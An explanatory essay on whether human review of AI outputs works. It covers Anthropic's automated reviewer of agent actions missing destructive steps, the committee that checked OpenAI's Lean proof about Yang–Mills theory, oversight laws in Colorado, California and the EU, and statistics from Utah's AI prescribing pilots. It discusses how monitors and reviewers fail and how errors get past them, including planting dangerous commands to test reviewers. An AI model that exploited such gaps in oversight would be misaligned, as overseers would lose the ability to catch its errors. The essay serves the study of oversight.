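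Users also know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work may or may not include permission to delete its history. Only the user can settle that, which is a good reason to ask her about the few actions where her intention is unclear and not about the rest. Both companies' systems already return to the user after repeated refusals.

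Like a lawyer's signature, an approval records whom to question when something goes wrong. Refusals can also help test the automated reviewers, and some of Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused approval. These uses depend on someone keeping the records, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

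## The committee that accepted an AI proof in physics

A doctor who approves a drafted reply has to judge all of it. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking and leave human reviewers with a narrower question. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

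Yang–Mills theory, from 1954, describes three of the four fundamental forces. Its pure version covers only force carriers, not matter. Physicists use the theory with well-tested approximations, but according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, nobody had proved that the exact theory satisfies a consistent set of axioms. Whether it has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero, is a separate question. A million-dollar Millennium Prize requires answering both, and DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had answered only half.

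### What the committee checked

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organise groups to make sense of the manuscripts. For Yang–Mills it approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about the theory, and he put together the committee. Its members included Arthur Jaffe, a leading figure in making such theories mathematically consistent, and Michael Douglas, who has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. It also included Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, mathematically skilled physicists who, as far as 4 gravitons knows, had no direct connection to the problem.

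Gross is not known for this kind of mathematics, and 4 gravitons thinks OpenAI chose him to win a leading physicist's approval. If so, the company was relying on source credibility, and his name alone would have been weak evidence. The other members had more specific expertise. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the description of the prize problem, so Jaffe was unusually well placed to say whether a theorem answered it. Douglas appears to be behind *lgt*, a project that proves a mass gap for a simplified version of the theory in Lean, the proof checker OpenAI used, so at least one member could probably read the code.

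On 27 October, the committee declined to publish the 1,147 pages of material before checking them, as Lausson reported in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (2026). A week later, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They announced the proof's release on 9 November, with part of it still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026).

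By 25 November they had finished checking OpenAI's first submission, and they set out what they had and had not established:

| Question | Who or what checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step of the proof follow? | Lean | Yes |
| Does the formal theorem describe Yang–Mills theory? | The committee | Not quite as OpenAI first stated it, but the proof passed stronger tests |
| Does the submission properly credit earlier work? | The committee | No |
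| Are OpenAI's remaining proofs correct? | Nobody yet | Released as "unassessed", with known problems listed |

Douglas and colleagues wrote that, for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them, so the announcement was right.

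The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, though the committee's statement does not name that work. Its endorsement does not cover the mass gap, which was never part of the claim, or anything beyond pure Yang–Mills theory. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), where Gross works, presents pure Yang–Mills theory as one part of a larger result that also covers quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the theory, and ways of completing the Standard Model of particle physics.

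### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A proof in Lean is a computer program that compiles only if every inference follows the rules of logic. But Lean cannot check whether the definitions match what mathematicians mean by the same words.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers, and it would look right. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and its negation is easy to prove. The result would be a valid, computer-checked proof that "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false, but it would have no bearing on the real theorem, which covers only positive numbers.

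A missing condition can also make a hard problem easy. A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and mathematicians have long wondered whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose a programmer defines a perfect number as one that is *no greater than* that sum. Then 945 qualifies, because its smaller divisors add up to 975, and Lean will accept a short proof that an odd perfect number exists. An expert could spot the mistake by reading one line of the definition, without looking at the proof.

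Long before OpenAI's announcement, Washburn (2025), a newcomer to a Lean forum, posted in *New Member* what he described as a complete proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem. The code had 9,250 lines with no gaps and was built on his own axiomatic framework. The final theorem is that some objects satisfy a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym". Compiling the code cannot show whether that condition describes the theory physicists use, and experts still regard the mass gap as open.

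Mismatches between a paper and its code are fairly common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with Lean code. Xena reports that of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that all of the code did, but a reader who assumed that having Lean code meant the main result was proved would have been wrong about one in eight of them. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records a dispute over whether the proof's formal statement accurately expresses the informal one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats that question as part of the independent mathematical review, which was still incomplete in September.

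Sometimes a proof is evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

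That reassurance doesn't apply to Yang–Mills. OpenAI's theorem is an existence claim, and leaving out a condition makes such a claim easier to prove. The code would have compiled whether or not the theorem was strong enough, so somebody who knew the physics had to read the statement.

The mechanical check can also fail. Lean has had a soundness bug that could let it accept an invalid proof, and Xena warns that it may have others. But Lean's mistakes should have little in common with a physicist's mistakes about definitions, so the two checks are much closer to independent evidence than a doctor's approval of a draft he has just read.

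### Ten problems that were already solved

A proof checker would not have prevented OpenAI's embarrassment a year earlier. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke posted that he and a colleague had used GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

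Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher who had promoted the result, apologised and said that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

Sellke's wording was accurate, though easy to misread. He and his colleague had established that solutions existed. The only support for Weil's claim that nobody had solved the problems before was the label on Bloom's site, and the papers GPT-5 had found contradicted the claim. Readers had good reason to believe a senior figure at the company that made the model, but his position was not evidence that he had checked this point.

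Lean could not have caught the error in the Erdős case, because the mathematics was sound and the false claim was about who had done it first. Catching that kind of error takes someone who knows the literature. Gross's committee found a related fault in the Yang–Mills submission and published it alongside its endorsement. In the Erdős case, an outsider had to correct the record after the announcement. He could do so quickly because anyone could look up the papers, as with a citation in a legal brief.

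By May 2026, OpenAI was bringing in experts before announcing results. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company announced a result on another Erdős problem, the unit-distance conjecture, together with comments from mathematicians who called the method "clever" and "elegant". Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes one of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, cautioning that the result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

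Her point applies to any endorsement of a result that a company has selected. Experts can confirm that one proof is right, but readers may then trust the model's other proofs, which the experts never saw. OpenAI supplied some of the missing context when it released 722 manuscripts. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and fell into 372 families of results, and about half were unverified at release. OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error. Readers could not have learned about that error from the committee's approval of the Yang–Mills proof.

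### Endorsements without a proof checker

The committee's endorsement was informative mainly because Lean had already checked the proof, which left the committee little to judge. Its five members could not have verified every step of 1,147 pages in a month, but they could examine the definitions closely, and several had spent years on the subject. They also reported a real weakness in the theorem, which is better evidence of a careful check than the approval rate the clinic's manager relied on.

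The committee is an imperfect model. OpenAI approached its chair, and we can't estimate its false-approval rate from one accepted proof. For the first two weeks, outsiders had to take the committee's word for what the proof contained, and many objected. Douglas and colleagues still think a short check before release is valuable, because readers then receive the material with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they concluded that the group applying a policy on delays shouldn't also set it, and promised that, until physicists have discussed the matter openly, they won't hold anything back. Releasing material labelled "unassessed" is a reasonable compromise, since other people can start checking it without assuming that the committee already has.

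An endorsement also means more if the endorser is prepared to withhold it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, though he could easily have read a few files and said something encouraging. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine powerful enough to compile the proof.

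No program can certify that a reply to a patient is right. The doctor has to judge the facts, the reasoning and whether the advice suits this patient, so his approval covers far more than the committee's did, with much less to support it. Software can do some of the checking, which would give the doctor more time for the checks that need his judgment. For example, a program could flag every draft that recommends ibuprofen to someone whose record shows poor kidney function, although it would miss a patient whose kidneys nobody had tested.

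He could also say what he had checked, which requires no proof checker. Taking responsibility is not enough. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a paper on the history of peer review, discloses that Claude helped with its literature search, drafting and checking, and that other language models reviewed the drafts. Its author accepts responsibility for any errors. Readers learn from this note whom to blame, but not which of the references a person has read. A more useful note on the ibuprofen reply would say that the doctor had compared it with the patient's list of medicines but had not looked at her blood tests. She could then ask him to look at the tests before she took the tablets, without knowing any pharmacology.

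## Laws that require or reward human review

Few laws would require the doctor to tell the patient what he had checked. Lawmakers more often call for a human reviewer and leave the quality of the review to the reviewer's employer. Some laws require a reviewer, while others reward organisations for having one by exempting them from certain duties. In both cases, it matters whether the law requires only a reviewer or also evidence that the review works.

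### Can an oversight rule do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

Governments like algorithms because they may produce accurate and consistent decisions, but people worry about errors, bias and rigid treatment of unusual cases. Putting a human in charge seems to keep the benefits and remove the dangers, but this works only if the human can correct the algorithm's mistakes. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can. When policymakers did mention research, they usually warned that people rely too much on algorithms, and Green argues that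 most studies support that warning.

Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who oversees it. The public gets a false sense of security, the agency and the vendor escape scrutiny, and the employee is blamed for mistakes they had little power to prevent.

The experiments on reviewers only partly support Green, since the physicians in the heart-sound study overruled 58% of the wrong answers in the last block. Whether imperfect oversight does harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a benefits office's caseworkers wrongly reject 500 eligible people a year. An algorithm would wrongly reject 1,000, but employees reviewing its rejections would reverse 40% of those errors, leaving 600. Compared with the algorithm alone, the reviewers save 400 people from a wrongful rejection.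 But if the office would never have adopted the algorithm without them, 100 more people are wrongly rejected than before. Green's second criticism applies when the promise of oversight leads an agency to adopt an algorithm, which is hard to prove in any particular case.

He proposes that a government agency justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that its reviewers can do what the agency expects of them, and obtain public approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or to run them unsupervised. Of the rules and proposals discussed here, his comes closest to requiring proof that review works.

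In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a later article for general readers, extends the argument to patients' trust. In its example, two hospitals plan treatments with an AI called DocBot, but only one has doctors review the plans. DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors 80%, so it is hard for the doctors to know when to overrule it. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no and the doctors' errors are independent of DocBot's, they will disagree with it about 26 patients in 100. Doctors who always stood by their own view would correct 8 errors and introduce 18.

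Patients may still trust the hospital with the doctors more. They may assume that a doctor can explain DocBot's diagnosis, even if she understands it no better than they do, or that she can change it, even if the hospital hasn't given her the authority. So a sign-off can create unwarranted trust in the reviewer's ability to explain or change an output, as well as in the output's accuracy.

In-Mind calls the evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI "strong", but that overstates it. It cites two sources for people feeling more comfortable when a human is involved, and in one of them, the experiment by Reis and colleagues, adding a doctor to a chatbot's label did not raise ratings. The savings bank's customers did respond to a banker's name, though, so the danger is real.

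### What reviewers can do besides catch errors

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of many roles a person can have in an automated decision. That person might also take responsibility for the decision, treat the people it affects with dignity, explain it to them or slow the process down. This is the best argument for keeping people involved even when they don't improve accuracy. But Crootof and colleagues criticise oversight as governments usually practise it. They say lawmakers add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without thinking about how the two will work together, and they want lawmakers to decide which role the person is supposed to fill.

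A reviewer whose role is to hear complaints needs time to listen and the power to change the decision, but she doesn't have to predict better than the AI. Suppose a landlord's AI rejects a tenant because it has confused her with someone who has the same name and large debts. The tenant can explain the mistake, which gives the reviewer information the AI lacked. The clinic's doctor gets no such information from rereading a draft. But if the reviewer can't act on what she hears, the tenant's explanation won't change the outcome, so accountability and dignity don't justify having a reviewer in name only.

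In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are fallible and may have bad incentives, but thinks institutions can allow for this. Democracies hold elections, publish records and let courts review decisions so that they don't have to rely on politicians being honest. Laux would apply similar checks to the people who oversee AI, such as making them justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together.

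His approach is more practical than waiting for reliable reviewers, but group decisions help only if the members think independently. Two independent reviewers who each miss 42% of errors, as the physicians did, will both miss only about 18% of them. If the second reviewer trusts the first, as some of the lawyers who signed AI-written filings did, the figure stays close to 42%.

### When Colorado presumes that an AI influenced a decision

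Colorado has gone further than most governments in asking what a human reviewer actually did. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates AI and other automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. It replaces a 2024 law that never came into force, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An organisation that uses such a system must give people notice. If it turns someone down, it must also explain the system's role within 30 days and offer them a human review of the decision.

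An employer has no such duties if the AI's output made no real difference to the decision, which many employers would like to claim. An outsider can't easily check this, because even the hiring manager may not know how much a score swayed her. The legislature therefore allowed the state's Attorney General to write rules on when to presume that an output made a difference. He adopted them on 19 November 2026, although they are not yet final. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions. If an AI's output ranks, scores or classifies a candidate or makes a recommendation about her, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it made a difference unless the employer shows otherwise.

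The presumption was narrower in earlier drafts. In the August draft, it arose only if the output also agreed with the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, and the October draft kept this condition. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the condition "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because a skilled reviewer will often reach the same answer as an accurate AI without relying on it.

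He was right that one agreement proves very little. A manager who decides for herself would agree with an equally accurate AI 82% of the time, like the independent judge the clinic's patient imagined, so a single agreement multiplies the odds that she is copying by only about 1.2. A long run of agreement is stronger evidence, because an independent manager would have only about a 2% chance of agreeing with the AI 20 times in a row, unless the cases were easy.

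In the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, the presumption no longer depends on the employer agreeing with the AI's output. Crenshaw had asked the state to remove the presumption, but it now covers more decisions, because the employer only has to have seen the output. This is reasonable, because a score can influence someone who doesn't follow it. Suppose a manager would have rated a candidate 8 out of 10, sees an AI score of 3 and settles on 6. She still disagrees with the AI, but she has moved 40% of the way towards its score, and the candidate may lose the job as a result.

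### What counts as evidence against the presumption

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the rules list whether that person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had enough time to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
- knew the subject well enough.

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the AI. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". The employer can't rebut it if she simply hires the person at the top of the AI's list.

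This test requires much more than a reviewer's presence. Interviews and work samples may contain information the AI never had, and a record of them is better evidence of independent judgment than a manager's word. The state could have required even more. Its August draft offered two versions of the test. The second would be easier for employers to satisfy, in the view of Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, and the October draft adopted it with the Chamber's support. EPIC, a privacy group, and other consumer advocates urged stronger rules.

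But all this evidence concerns the conditions of a review, not its results. The physicians in the heart-sound study would have met most of these conditions, yet they approved many wrong answers. Disagreeing with the AI doesn't prove that a review is good either, since the savings bank's bankers often overruled it without detectably improving its advice.

The presumption only settles whether the law covers a decision. A manager who ignores the AI and chooses badly has still shown that the AI didn't influence her. If an employer rebuts the presumption, it owes the candidate no notice about the AI, no explanation of its role and no human review under this law. The statute doesn't require employers to submit their evidence to anyone in advance, so an employer can decide for itself that its reviews are good enough, and a rejected candidate who never hears about the AI is unlikely to complain.

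California rewards human involvement more directly. Its rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only when a business uses an AI's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble Colorado's, but Colorado starts by presuming that the AI mattered. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado to presume the opposite for general-purpose AI tools whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, a condition that could have been met even if the human never used that authority.

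### Human review after a rejection

Candidates whom the law covers can ask for "meaningful human review" after a rejection. The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the AI is for, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. Crenshaw left out most of this definition when telling the state that the statute requires only training and authority.

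The Attorney General's rules add deadlines. Staney reports that an employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" the reviewer. Some reviewers do hand their work to AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

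Review on request has two advantages over routine approval. A candidate can supply facts that the AI and the first reviewer lacked, and her complaint is a sign that something may be wrong. If 10% of rejections are mistaken, and people with a mistaken rejection are three times as likely to ask for a review, then 25% of the cases that reviewers see will be mistakes. This gives reviewers more reason to stay alert than if only 10% of their cases were mistakes.

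The law requires the reviewer to follow a proper process, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes she corrects. The phrase "does not default to the system output" comes closest to a standard of performance, but a single upheld rejection can't show whether she met it. The right also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a busy employer may be able to refuse.

Colorado's August draft would have required that rejected people receive an explanation covering the role of any human reviewer. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a landlord tells a tenant that an employee reviewed the AI's score and the information that went into it. This is better than a bare "human-reviewed" label because the tenant learns what the employee looked at, but the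 tenant still can't tell whether the employee ever changes a score.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and he will usually have to give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first. For now, a court order prevents him from enforcing it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. According to Staney, the order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

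The law would hardly affect the clinic with the ibuprofen reply, even if the clinic were in Colorado. It exempts health-care providers covered by the federal medical privacy law from most of its requirements, except in employment decisions. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and some details if an AI helps decide who gets financial assistance.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

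Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that build AI systems. They must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

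The word "effectively" suggests a standard of performance, but the detailed duties concern what overseers can do and what they know. A company could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear interface, an override button and a warning about automation bias, without finding out how often anyone uses the button correctly. Warnings are a weak remedy, since the developers who knew of security problems with AI agents were more likely than others to approve some actions without close review. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether the EU should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They point out that a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause over-reliance. A company that sells an AI to hospitals doesn't control all of those conditions, such as how many cases each doctor must review.

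In-Mind calls the EU's approach "at best, empirically naïve", partly because it relies on overseers to reduce risk and neglects their other roles. This is a little harsh, since the Act also requires developers to assess risks before sale and monitor their systems afterwards. Identifying people at a distance is the riskiest use of facial recognition and similar technology, and Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is close to what Laux recommends, and the most important part is that the checks are separate. The Act allows exceptions for police and border control.

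The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also challenges the idea that adding a person is enough to prevent harm. Its 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, examines common assumptions about what overseers can do and suggests ways to support their work.

Companies have time to work out what effective oversight means because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). McClune complains that nobody has told companies exactly how to comply. Technical standards could still require them to test overseers on outputs known to be wrong. Companies would then have to provide evidence that their oversight works, without any change to the text of Article 14.

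### Article 50(4) and the editor's exemption

Under Article 50(4) of the same Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This safeguard doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty.

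Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, a clinic can publish an AI-written article about a painkiller shortage on its website without mentioning the AI if a doctor reviews the article and the clinic takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule covers published text, not private replies to patients. It doesn't specify what the doctor must check, how long the review should take or what record to keep. Of the rules discussed here, it requires the least evidence that the review works.

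There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The notice it removes may not help readers much, since Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered belief in true and false headlines about equally. A good editor can correct a false claim before anyone reads it, which helps readers more than a general warning does. When someone takes editorial responsibility, readers also know whom to hold to account, as a court does when a lawyer signs a filing.

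But this case depends on the editor being good, and publishers have an incentive to accept a worse one. An AI notice can reduce trust, so a publisher that wants to avoid that loss needs a reviewer, and a quick reviewer costs less than a careful one.

A clinic whose doctor checks every dose and one whose doctor corrects only the spelling could both claim the exemption, and readers couldn't tell which kind of review had been done. The EU could keep the exemption but ask publishers for a short record of what the editor checked and changed. The record wouldn't prove that the editor had caught the errors, but a regulator could compare it with the AI's draft.

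## Utah's prescribing pilot and how to measure reviewers

Utah asks for evidence before it lets a company reduce human review. The state's Office of AI Policy can temporarily relax a rule for one company to learn whether the rule should change. One such pilot began in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses milder acne in adults and prescribes treatment without a doctor's visit.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and finally checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes two independent physicians approving each prescription at first and a monthly sample of at least 10% at the end.

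The AI can prescribe only certain skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules called hard stops make it refuse a request or pass it to a physician if, for example, the patient is pregnant or has severe acne. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases", which seems to conflict with moving on after 100 patients.

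Nolla must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can end the pilot at any time. But these safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem, and the FAQ lists no error rate that would stop the pilot. Utah publishes its agreements with companies, reports to the legislature every year, and says outside auditors will check the companies' claims.

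Every prescription carries a supervising physician's name at every stage of the pilot, so a patient sees the same kind of sign-off whether two physicians approved her prescription or nobody looked at it.

### Early results from prescription renewals

Nolla's pilot is only two months old, so the best early evidence comes from Utah's first prescribing pilot, which launched in January 2026. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports a charge of $4 per renewal.

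The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000. Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

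In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every renewal. The reply gave no figure for how many errors those physicians caught. The state instead invited the board to look at how often they agreed with the AI, which does not measure how well they catch its errors.

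The first five months of results came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. One physician or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

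The second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so this step could raise the figure but not lower it. Someone would have had to review the 91% again to find any renewals the first physician had wrongly approved. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of catching anything it had failed to ask about.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state wrote that it was in no rush for that to happen, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Caution is sensible because tuning an AI to reviewers' verdicts also trains it to repeat their mistakes.

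The state's other evidence is reassuring but limited. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. The State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state has since started an independent review.

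### Who pays the reviewers

Doctronic's reviewers work for the company whose AI they check. Each company in the renewals pilots also employs the physician named on its prescriptions. The FAQ calls Nolla's two reviewers independent but doesn't say who pays them.

Review is expensive compared with the $4 price of the service. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of it. A company can cut that cost only by reaching the next stage, which becomes harder each time a reviewer disagrees with the AI.

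A threshold based on agreement is also easier to meet when reviewers are lax. The clinic's model would meet Nolla's 95% threshold with the lax reviewer, who approves 96.2% of its drafts, but not with the strict one, who approves 87.5%. The state would then reduce review where it had been weakest.

The Doctronic agreement reduces a physician's risk in being the named prescriber of an AI renewal. Utah's licensing division won't enforce several conduct rules against a physician merely for being named, though patients can still sue. The company must also tell pharmacists that the renewal came from an AI.

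### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians review 100 of Nolla's prescriptions and find nothing wrong. If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong, 100 in a row would be correct only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). So 100 clean cases put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so after 500 it falls to about 0.6%.

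All this assumes that the physicians would have caught every error. If they catch a share *s* of errors, the limit *p* on the true error rate after *n* clean reviews comes from

(1 − p·s)ⁿ = 0.05

The limit is the usual one divided by *s*, so it doubles if reviewers catch only half of the errors:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Limit after 100 clean reviews | Limit after 500 clean reviews |
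|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 58% (physicians in the heart-sound study) | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 20% (the clinic's lax reviewer) | 14.8% | 3.0% |

If the reviewer is lax, 500 clean cases are no stronger evidence than 100 clean cases from a perfect reviewer. Reviewing more cases can't show which row of the table applies.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of cases in the run. Doctronic's AI could originally leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind. If 2% of those were for blood thinners, physicians would have seen five, and five clean cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Utah has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions, which lowers the limit for each group to about 1.2%, assuming perfect reviewers. This is an improvement, and it requires the company to do much more reviewing.

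The count also needs to start over when the AI changes. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned, according to TechTarget, that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would show little about the new one.

### How quickly a sample reveals a problem

In the last stage, physicians check only a sample, so the AI can get worse for some time before anyone sees a bad prescription. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 at random. The table shows how likely one week's sample is to expose at least one error, and how long it takes to have a 95% chance of exposing one.

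| Prescriptions that are wrong | Chance in one week, reviewer catches all errors | Chance in one week, reviewer catches half | Weeks to reach a 95% chance, reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 30 |
| 2% | 33% | 18% | 15 |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 99% | 88% | 2 |

Checking a sample reveals a collapse in the AI's accuracy almost at once but may take months to reveal a small decline. At an error rate of 2%, about 60 patients would receive a wrong prescription in those 15 weeks. Even then, the state couldn't tell from one error whether the AI had got worse or had always made an occasional mistake.

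The number of cases checked matters, not the percentage. Checking 10% of 200 prescriptions covers 20, but 10% of 50 is only five, so a small service needs to check a larger share. Checking monthly instead of weekly would find the same errors, some of them weeks later. Physicians could learn more from the same number of checks by concentrating on patients who narrowly avoided a hard stop, as long as they still checked some random cases to estimate the overall error rate.

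### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to plant known errors in the material he reviews. Airport X-ray machines do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. The machine records whether the screener flags it, then reveals that the threat was fake. Anthropic did the same when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' coding sessions.

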